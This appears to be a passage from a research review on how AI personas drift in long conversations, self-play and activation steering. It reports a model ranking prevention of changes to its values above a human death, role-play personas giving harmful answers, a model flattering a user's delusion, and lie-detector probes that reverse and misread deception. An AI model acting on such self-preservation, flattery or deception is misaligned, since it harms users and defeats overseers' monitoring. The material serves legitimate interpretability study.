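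After a simulated divorce, GPT-4o mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness both fell by more than 12. These large drops are hard to reconcile with the study's summary table, which lists divorce as the event with the smallest average effect on Claude. The changes in GPT-4o mini are easier to accept, but the prompt explicitly told the model to consider its situation, so it may have given the answers expected of a recently divorced person.

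An assigned personality weakened the effect. When the researchers first told GPT-4o mini to be highly extraverted, the news of the divorce lowered its extraversion by only 3.3 points. When they told it to be introverted, its extraversion rose by 0.7 points. Although the introvert's score had little room to fall, the extravert's had plenty, so the personality description probably counteracted the news. The benchmark doesn't include longer versions of the description or the news, so we can't tell whether ten pages about an unhappy marriage would overcome the assigned personality.

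The study of writing tasks by Trhlik and colleagues also used very short contexts. One line before the question named the task, and one after it asked the model to reason within that task. For comparison, the researchers changed the wording or the sampling temperature instead of the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in how the model ranked countries in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rewording did so in 10 per cent and changing the temperature in 5 per cent, which is about what chance alone would produce.

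Even so, much of the models' value ordering stayed the same across tasks. For 50 outcomes, ranging from money to nuclear war, rankings from different tasks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. Yet 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. A trait defined as "values lives above money" could therefore look independent of context even though the exact ranking changes with the task.

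The finer rankings can matter a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. They also didn't test a longer version of any task, such as a half-finished essay, so we can't tell from the study whether more context would also have changed the broad ordering.

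## Experiments in which long conversations restore the default

A persona prompt usually comes once, at the start of a conversation, and most of what follows has little to do with the character. Several experiments find that in such conversations the assigned persona fades and the default returns (reversion). A trait that the prompt changes in the first reply may be back near its usual value by the hundredth.

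### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of just over 100 rounds, each with one user message and one reply. Six were open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, with 4 to 49 billion weights, and the seventh was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt contained a paragraph about the character and an instruction never to reveal that the model was an AI. As a baseline, the models also held the same conversations without a persona.

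In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, fears and weekends. In the other half, the user sent requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help planning a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers cut each recorded conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds to the full length. At each cut, they added a test question as the user's next message. The questions were the same at every cut, so any change in the answers from one cut to the next came from the rounds in between.

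The replies fitted the characters less well as both kinds of conversation went on, but the decline came much sooner in the task conversations. A judge model's ratings of fit had fallen significantly by round 7 of those conversations and never recovered. In the interviews, the fall became significant only in the final rounds.

Big Five scores moved away from each character's reference profile and towards the no-persona baseline. They were significantly closer to the baseline after task conversations than after interviews. These results alone don't prove that the model reverted to its default, because scores that drifted to the middle of every scale might also end up closer to the baseline.

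The wording of the replies is better evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used software to find sets of words that distinguished persona replies from baseline replies. For example, Gemini's replies as Gaston contained "Magnificent", while its baseline replies contained "As an AI". As the conversations went on, the persona's words became rarer and the baseline's more common. After the full conversations, the software found 41 per cent fewer of these sets than at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7 per cent). The models had moved a good part of the way back to their defaults.

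Even the longest conversation filled only about three-quarters of a context window, so the loss of the persona prompt from context does not explain the return to default. A general loss of ability is also a poor explanation, at least for the interviews, because the models got better at following ordinary instructions as the interviews went on.

Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost a significant part of them. The researchers sorted the models into three size classes, with Gemini in the top one, and estimated how the loss over a conversation depended on size. For questions about the character's own life and expertise, the coefficient was 17.9 points in favour of larger models (95 per cent interval 12.9 to 23.0). For the error in Big Five scores, it was 4.6 points, a much less certain estimate (0.7 to 8.6).

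### Refusals that overshoot the default

Harm avoidance is one of the usual candidates for a fixed trait, but models assigned a persona answered harmful requests more often than the baseline models did from the first reply. Over the conversations, their refusal rates for harmful requests rose until they reached or passed the baseline. When first asked about the most painful way to kill someone, Gemma 3 27B in the role of Lestat began talking about pressure points, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused to answer in the same role.

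From the start, the personas refused harmless questions that only sound dangerous more often than the baseline did. These refusals became less common in the task conversations, as expected from simple reversion, but even more common in the interviews, which simple reversion can't explain. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped a user stage a massacre for a television show but refused after 102 rounds. A long role-play as a villain may make an ambiguous question look more sinister, though the study doesn't test this.

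These findings are among the more reliable in the study. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge model's decisions about refusals and agreed with 98 per cent of them. For Big Five ratings, the researcher's scores matched the model's exactly in 62 per cent of cases and were within one point in 88 per cent.

### Why an assigned persona fades

An early explanation for the return to the default is that the network's attention to the persona prompt weakens as the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B chat talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." In each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a short program, such as one that estimated the probability that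 the text was French. On average over 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less and less, and gradually began to follow their partner's.

In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the researchers measured the share of attention that one part of the network gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had spread evenly over the text, the share would have fallen with every new token. So even here, length alone does not explain the decline.

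Li and colleagues point out that they had only shown attention and obedience falling together. They also built a method that increases the attention a model gives to its system prompt. It kept models following their instructions and reduced performance less than two alternatives did. This makes it more plausible that attention plays a causal role. But increasing attention to an instruction could make a model follow it better even if something other than a loss of attention had weakened the instruction's effect.

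A different explanation follows from the theory that a model's own replies are evidence about who is speaking. When a user asks Gaston for a shortbread recipe, most of the reply is about flour, butter and sugar and reads much as the default persona would have written it, so each such reply is a small piece of evidence for the default.

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a persona prompt starts the model at log-odds of 4, or a 98 per cent chance of answering in character. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, as in the earlier invented example, 16 replies in the default style would lower that chance to 50 per cent, and 36 would lower it to 12 per cent. Real replies would mix the two styles, so the chance would fall more slowly.

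The contrast between interviews and tasks supports this second explanation. The differences remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of tokens. If only the distance from the persona prompt mattered, the personas should have faded at the same rate in both. An interview question about Gaston's childhood, however, practically requires the model to write more text as Gaston, which renews the evidence for the character.

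This argument is limited because the user's messages also differ between the two settings, and a request for a recipe itself suggests an ordinary conversation with an assistant. Some of the ratings also compared different kinds of reply, and a recipe gives a model less room to show character than a childhood memory does. The Big Five comparison avoids the second problem because the test questions were the same after both kinds of conversation.

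Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise got worse in both settings, with no significant difference between them. The same was mostly true of the distance between the Big Five scores and the character's reference profile. Something common to both settings must therefore also weaken the persona, and weaker attention to the prompt is a reasonable candidate.

Newer work suggests that a persona's position in the context matters as well as its presence. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines AI agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but is still represented in the conversation. These agents can revert to the default assistant even though they still have information about the persona, so evidence in the conversation may let a model know about a character without being enough to make it speak as that character.

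### Repeating the persona instruction

If a persona fades because its description is too far back in the conversation, repeating the description should help. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when to repeat it and in what form. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The student told a friend, played by another model, about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages from the student and 14 from the friend.

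After every four messages, four judge models rated only those messages on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms, with a maximum of 54 points. Some conversations received the full persona text again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. These came either on a fixed schedule or when the score differed from its starting value by more than about 4.3 points. In other conversations, another model compared the current ratings with the starting ones and wrote a new instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

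| What the model received | Average score, first check | Average score, last check | Decline slowed by, points per check (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 0.53 (0.27–0.79) |
| Reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 0.65 (0.39–0.91) |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 0.83 (0.57–1.09) |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 0.92 (0.66–1.18) |
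| Instruction about specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 2.07 (1.81–2.33) |

Without any reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per check after the second check. Repeating the full persona slowed this decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and the short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. Waiting for the score to change before intervening had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule.

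Each repetition had a brief effect. When the researchers repeated the full persona on the normal schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a repetition and fell by 5.2 points over intervals without one. The intervals without a repetition include the steep drop at the start, which exaggerates the difference. The researchers also removed each repeated instruction from the context after one reply, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the repetitions accumulated.

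The instruction about specific behaviours cut the rate of decline by 87 per cent. This agrees with the earlier finding that persona descriptions work better when their words map onto actions. But the model that wrote the instructions was given ratings on the same items that the judges used to measure success. Telling a student which symptoms score too low will naturally raise those scores, whether or not the student becomes more convincing.

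Leins and colleagues compared each conversation with its own beginning, not with the default persona, so they found persona drift but not necessarily a return to the default. Part of the decline may be natural, since a student who has already admitted to forgetting her homework and daydreaming in class may have no more symptoms to report by the seventh check.

Still, the result complicates the contrast between interviews and tasks, because the symptoms faded within 14 replies even though the whole conversation was about the character's own day. The model may have described the symptoms without showing them. A well-organised paragraph about being disorganised matches the persona in content but the default in style, and a model that learns from its own replies could pick up either.

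### Conversations between copies of one model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, nearly all the text in the context comes from the same network, so self-play should show where a model's own replies lead when no human interrupts. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. They told one copy to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Seven models debated for the full 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 debated for 10.

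The researchers turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic so that debates about zoos and taxes would not differ just because of their subjects. The debates began in a shared region, and each model's messages then moved towards their own region. This also happened when both copies of a model had the neutral role of "discussant", and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

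Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these areas are with a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 to mean the areas are separate.

But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance from a point to a cluster equals the squared distance to the cluster's centre plus the cluster's spread, and the score divides this total by the spread. Two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that, which is possible because the nearest other model, Gemini Flash, had tightly bunched final messages.

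Other results support a modest difference between models. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer each point is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the final messages by model gave 0.066, which is well beyond chance but close to zero, so the areas are real tendencies that overlap a great deal. Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, as expected after removing the topic averages.

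When Ko and Geiping paired different models, some changed more than others. They measured how far each model's final message moved from its self-play position towards its partner's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27 on average. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, though the pair results include only one partner for it, GPT-4o mini. On average, the final messages of two different models were 24 per cent closer together than in self-play. The two GPT models' messages were 68 per cent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were slightly further apart.

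### Do the embeddings capture traits or style?

An embedding reflects both the content and the style of a message. If one model tends to write short sentences and another tends to use bullet points, their messages may form separate clusters even when they express the same views. Separate clusters therefore don't prove that the models have different values.

To interpret the areas, Ko and Geiping had a judge model score the messages on conversational traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.12. Claude Haiku's partners also did so more. Grok disagreed with its partner most often, and Nemotron spoke forcefully but mostly agreed. These habits go beyond punctuation, but they are closer to conversational manner than to honesty or concern for others.

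The models also rated their own stance on each topic after every turn. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level, with Grok more supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. In the mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften whichever side they had to defend, and GPT sometimes moved from opposition towards support. Grok kept its strong position even as its messages became more like its partner's in the embedding space.

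Some of the change was common to all the models. Between the opening and closing turns, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and direct rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The models seem to drift from their assigned role as opponents back to their friendly default persona, although two people might also become more agreeable after running out of arguments.

Self-play can also end far from the default. Ko and Geiping describe a pattern from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025. In at least 90 per cent of self-play conversations, the two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's positive tone until little else remains.

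Few users would recognise this as the ordinary Claude. A long conversation can evidently strengthen some of a model's tendencies until it no longer behaves as usual, so a model that follows its tendencies is not necessarily returning to its default. The subject of the conversation also matters. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant in long coding and writing conversations but moved away from it in discussions of philosophy or emotional problems, though *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift from the default persona in long coding sessions as well.

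### Separating length from strength

Bigelow and colleagues found that longer contexts bring out an assigned character, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that they make it fade. Both findings can be right because the added text differed. In the many-shot experiment, every new exchange showed the persona, so the evidence for it grew stronger as the context grew longer. The task conversations also grew longer, but most new exchanges showed little of the character. Experimenters need to vary length and strength of evidence separately to learn how each affects a trait.

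A two-by-two experiment with Martin, the used-car dealer, could vary the strength and length of the context separately. Each context would begin with the same one-line persona prompt and end with a buyer asking whether a car has been in a crash, when it has. Martin would lie in 4 or 64 exchanges, which sets the context's strength, out of a total of 80 or 800, which sets its length. The other exchanges would be neutral, about tyre prices and opening hours.

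Suppose the log-odds of lying start at −6, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Four lies then add 2 to the log-odds, and 64 lies add 8. The table shows the chance that Martin lies to the buyer, both if the extra length has no effect and if it halves the weight of the evidence.

| Context | 4 lies | 64 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 80 exchanges | 1.8% | 88% |
| 800 exchanges, length has no effect | 1.8% | 88% |
| 800 exchanges, length halves the evidence | 0.7% | 12% |

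If length does halve the evidence, an experimenter who tested only two of the four contexts could conclude either that length brings out the liar or that it restores the honest default, depending on which two were tested. Going from 4 lies in 80 exchanges to 64 in 800 would raise the rate from 1.8 to 12 per cent, while going from 64 in 80 to 64 in 800 would lower it from 88 to 12 per cent.

The experimenters would write all of Martin's replies in advance, because a model writing its own might answer honestly and weaken the evidence. They would spread the lies evenly and keep the last one at the same distance from the final question, so that recent lies did not have more influence in one context than in another. They would test the tyre prices and opening hours without any lies, to check that this material does not change the log-odds of lying. They would also hold conversations of both lengths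 without the persona to see whether the default itself changes.

Two additions would test the proposed causes of reversion. Researchers could rewrite the neutral replies in the default Assistant's polite voice, at the same length, to see whether default-style replies weaken the persona. They could also repeat the persona prompt just before the final question to see how much of the persona's weakening comes from the distance between the two.

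## Measurements inside the network during long conversations

The experiments so far measure only what a model writes, so they can show that Gaston fades over a hundred rounds but not what changes in the network as this happens. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model themselves and record the numbers the network computes at each step of a conversation. These numbers can help explain why a trait changed or stayed the same, though interpreting them is harder than it seems.

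### How researchers find a direction and test it

A network processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, each list has 5,376 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in this space that tracks a concept or a character.

The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. To find a direction for dishonesty, an experimenter would tell a model to answer some questions dishonestly and then to answer the same questions honestly. She would discard any answers that didn't follow the instruction. The direction v is then

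v = average activations over the dishonest answers − average activations over the honest answers

Features the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, largely cancel out. If a network had only two numbers per token, for example, the averages might be (3, 7) and (3, 2). Subtracting them gives the direction (0, 5), so the second number tracks dishonesty and the first is irrelevant. The experimenter can then measure how far any new answer lies along this direction, which is the answer's projection.

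Any other difference between the two sets also affects v. If the dishonest answers are shorter and more cheerful, the direction will partly measure length and cheerfulness.

Another method is to fit a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to predict a label such as "true" or "false". The weights also define a direction.

A projection onto v that rises with dishonesty shows only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, the experimenter steers the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, and checks whether its answers become more dishonest. The experiment also needs a control that uses a random vector of the same length, because a strong push in any direction can disrupt a network. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, steering acted like a change in the model's starting odds.

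### An axis for the default persona

To locate the default persona, Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, or 1,200 per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average of the default persona and called the result the Assistant Axis.

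In a separate analysis that did not use the default persona, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, and found nearly the same direction as before. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other, and the roles had similar positions along it in all three models. The default persona was close to the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle on the other main directions.

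Steering a model along the axis affected who it claimed to be. When prompted to play an economist, Qwen normally still said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style whatever their role. Moving a model away from the Assistant end therefore makes it more likely to adopt another persona, but doesn't determine which one.

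Part of the axis seems to form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models, which have had no post-training, towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. In its summary of the study, Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may have inherited properties from such characters.

### What moves a model along the axis

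Lu and colleagues tracked the default Assistant persona through longer conversations by having another model play the user. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains and gave the tested model no system prompt. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant persona in coding and writing conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This held for each of the three models used to play the user.

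Replies tended to be low on the axis after messages such as a user saying their hands shook too badly for a pottery class, or demanding that the model stop hedging about its own nature. They tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

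Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, a long conversation would have little lasting effect of its own, and a request for a checklist would immediately return the model to the Assistant persona.

The two percentages are weak evidence for this, because consecutive messages tend to be alike. If a user has written about grief for six turns, a seventh message about grief will predict a low position well but a change in position badly, whether or not the first six had a lasting effect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it. A better test would put the same message after conversations of different kinds and lengths. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with their test questions and found that the answers changed with the conversation. The latest message therefore can't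 be the only influence on an assigned persona.

### Does position on the axis predict behaviour?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful question. The researchers compared 2,750 opening turns, each followed by 440 harmful questions in separate runs.

The further the opening reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model later gave a harmful answer. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Away from that end, the rate of harmful answers depended a lot on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model is from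 its default, but it poorly predicts how the character the model adopts instead will behave.

The researchers also tested whether a model's position on the axis affects its behavior in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that he was developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen answered cautiously at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user pressed it, and it ended by telling him he was a pioneer. The researchers then replayed his messages and raised Qwen's position to about the Assistant's usual value whenever it fell below that. This time Qwen stayed cautious and didn't encourage the delusion.

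This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations, but it comes from a few chosen conversations. The intervention also changed Qwen's early replies, which became part of the context for later replies. Some of the improvement at the end may have come from these more cautious early replies rather than from the adjustment to the final reply.

### When the direction for "factual" reverses

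A direction's meaning may change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with yes/no questions in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", recorded the activations at the answer, and fitted a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one, then summed these differences. The sum is positive if the probe tends to score factual answers higher and negative if it tends to score false answers higher.

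A prompt of a few lines reversed the factuality probe's scores. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The probe then scored false answers to new science questions as more factual than true ones. The scores of a probe for ethical answers also reversed.

These probes may have learned only to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new factuality probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so it had to work on both. They then put one of two conversations before the questions. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god.

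The new probe's scores still reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. The model's own answers, measured by the percentage correct, changed in a similar way.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
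| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The model remained accurate on science questions after the chakra conversation, but it became less reliable on questions such as whether it was a large language model. A general knowledge test would not have detected the change. The consciousness figures call for some caution because the researchers counted denials of conscious experience as correct, and not everyone would agree that the matter is settled.

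For both conversations, the researchers had put another model's script in Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as similar as possible, the probe reversed in much the same way. A network apparently responds to the record of what "it" has said, whether or not it produced the words. This supports writing a character's earlier replies in advance, as in the proposed experiments with Martin.

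### Role-play compared with a story

Fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested two conversations in which the model wrote a science-fiction story at the user's request. The probe's scores hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They shifted somewhat after a story about a language model that shared the tested model's name and became conscious, but much less than after the conversation about consciousness.

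We would expect this if the context works as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who claims to be a god reveals more about the role he is playing than an author who writes about people living in the sun, since the author need not believe in them. But the comparison used only two stories, which differed from the conversations in subject, number of turns and use of the first person. A closer comparison would put the same claims into a story and a conversation of equal length.

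Other results suggest that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The scores then moved a good part of the way back, although false answers still ranked above factual ones.

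*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* had found no such shift in Llama 3.3 70B, even when the model adopted a historical persona from a list of facts. The studies used different models and kinds of context, so they don't directly contradict each other. Repeatedly making a claim in a conversation may affect a model's representation of that claim more than biographical facts do.

### Using short prompts to read long conversations

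Suppose an experimenter fits a lie detector to the activations of a model playing Martin, using short questions about cars. In the eightieth exchange of a role-play, Martin tells a buyer that worn brakes are new, and the detector classes the statement as true. The experimenter might conclude that the model made an honest mistake, when the direction the detector uses to separate true statements from false ones had reversed for anything to do with Martin's cars. Checking the detector on the capital of France might not reveal the problem, because general facts may be unaffected.

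She could instead test the detector on statements about brakes and mileage whose truth she knows, placed at the same point in the conversation. Fitting it on a wider range of contexts would also help but wouldn't guarantee correct readings. Lampinen and colleagues' improved probe worked on opposite day, but its readings still reversed in conversations that weren't in its training data.

Steering can fail in the same way. Pushing Gemma's activations along one direction made it answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier text. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. The push had similar effects on questions about consciousness before and after the conversation, so a successful check on one topic doesn't establish that a direction will work on another.

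The same caution applies to the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues derived from replies to single questions and then used on conversations of up to 15 turns. A low position on the axis during a conversation about grief could partly reflect the conversation's subject or tone. Subject and tone are less likely to be the whole explanation, because adjusting the position in the replayed conversation changed what Qwen wrote.

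### One direction for the preferences of many personas

Directions can also help show what different personas share. Each persona might have its own machinery for choosing what it likes, or all personas might use the same machinery with different results. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task. They then fitted a probe to predict these scores from each model's activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

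The researchers fitted this probe to the default persona and then applied it to Gemma in six other roles, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. Kross's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have failed for him. The probe's predictions had a weak but positive correlation of +0.24 with his preferences, and it also beat the corresponding baseline for each of the other roles.

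Steering gave much stronger results. The researchers added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six roles, this changed the share of choices in favour of a task from about 5 to 95 per cent. Steering could make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the direction simply makes a model obey its persona prompt.

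In open conversation, the same direction strengthened whichever persona was active. When the researchers asked Gemma to answer as Kross what makes a meaningful life, it refused the role and talked about empathy. With steering, it took up the role and praised betrayal and misfortune. On questions about Kross himself, steering raised a judge model's average rating of his evilness from 3.1 to 4.9. The default persona stayed at the bottom of the scale however strongly the researchers steered it, but its attitude changed in other ways, and it turned down some tasks as beneath it.

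Different personas appear to share the mechanism, but its content depends on the persona. A researcher could therefore find the network using the same direction in the first and hundredth replies of a role-play even if the character's preferences had reversed in between. Whether such a mechanism counts as a trait of the network is a separate, conceptual question.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of the Assistant beneath the other characters. If the Assistant were always present beneath them, a probe fitted to one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mostly towards the preferences of the persona used to fit the probe. Once the researchers allowed for this, the errors leaned no more towards the Assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas, and slightly less than towards the mathematician's.

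The direction isn't the only thing that drives the choices, since 98 to 99 per cent of Gemma's choices stayed the same when the researchers removed it from the model's activations. The sharing also didn't extend to every kind of persona. The researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character into the weights rather than the prompt, and found almost no correlation when they applied the Assistant's probe to it.

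Each prompted persona came from an instruction of about a paragraph. In the test closest to a longer conversation, the instruction for Kross came one exchange before the tasks and was followed by the reply "Understood." Steering then moved his choices between 10 and 90 per cent, compared with 6 and 94 per cent when the instruction was in the same message as the tasks. The experiment provides no evidence about what happens after a hundred exchanges.

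### Traits that steering does not increase

In a broader survey, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for traits that steering does not change. They covered 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits included ways of behaving as a therapist, a primary-school teacher and an autonomous agent, as well as general traits such as sarcasm and agreeableness. For each trait, they found a direction by subtracting averages, steered the models towards it and had gpt-oss-20b rate the replies from 0 to 100.

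A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by no more than 10 points. It counted as "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, and as "intractable" if it started below 70 and either hardly rose or gave no usable steering direction.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

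Exaggeration moved most in both models, rising 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. In Qwen, respectfulness, dependability, emotional steadiness, peacekeeping and trustworthiness moved least, each by less than 2 points. All nine traits of an effective agent, such as resourcefulness and keeping to a goal, were natural in both models. The unmoved traits look much like a description of the default persona. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapist traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models.

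These traits may not be fixed, because the researchers steered them only upwards. A respectfulness score that is already 95 can't rise by 10 points, just as Llama 3 8B could hardly become more agreeable in Miehling and colleagues' experiment. Testing whether respectfulness resists change would require steering the model towards rudeness. Zeng and colleagues did steer Qwen towards impoliteness as a separate trait, and its impoliteness score rose by 41 points, but they didn't report whether its respectfulness fell.

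Intractable traits start low, so they have room to rise, but some may seem intractable only because of a problem with the method. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples of evil answers that the subtraction requires, which left the researchers with no direction to test and made the trait look more fixed than it was. When they took a direction from a modified version of the model with weaker safeguards and added it to the original, the average score for evil reached 62, although replies varied widely and the model sometimes pulled back while reasoning about its answer.

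Steering Qwen towards two traits at once gave slight evidence that its default traits are somewhat resistant to change. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits ended up much weaker than when the researchers steered towards each one alone, and none of these pairs included a default trait. However, the researchers steered towards both traits in every pair, so any default trait was also being reinforced. Steering only towards a conflicting trait would better test a default trait's resistance.

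The audit used single questions with no conversation before them. It also lacked random directions as a control, and gpt-oss-20b graded its own replies. The audit's list of natural traits is useful for choosing what to test in longer conversations, but the audit didn't show that any of those traits would persist in them.

### What internal measurements add, and where they stop

The probability of an answer can change even when the answer itself doesn't, and steering is another way to detect such a change. An experimenter could steer Martin towards dishonesty at several points in a role-play and record how much steering it takes to change his answer. It might take strong steering in the first exchange but only slight steering in the eightieth, even if he told the truth each time without steering. She would need to check at each point that the steering direction still tracked dishonesty, and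 compare its effect with that of random directions.

Outside researchers can't make these measurements on closed models, because the developers don't release the weights. They therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which lost much of their assigned ADHD persona within 14 replies, moved back towards something like the Assistant Axis or changed in some other way. Results from open models are an uncertain guide to closed ones, since each developer trains its default persona differently.

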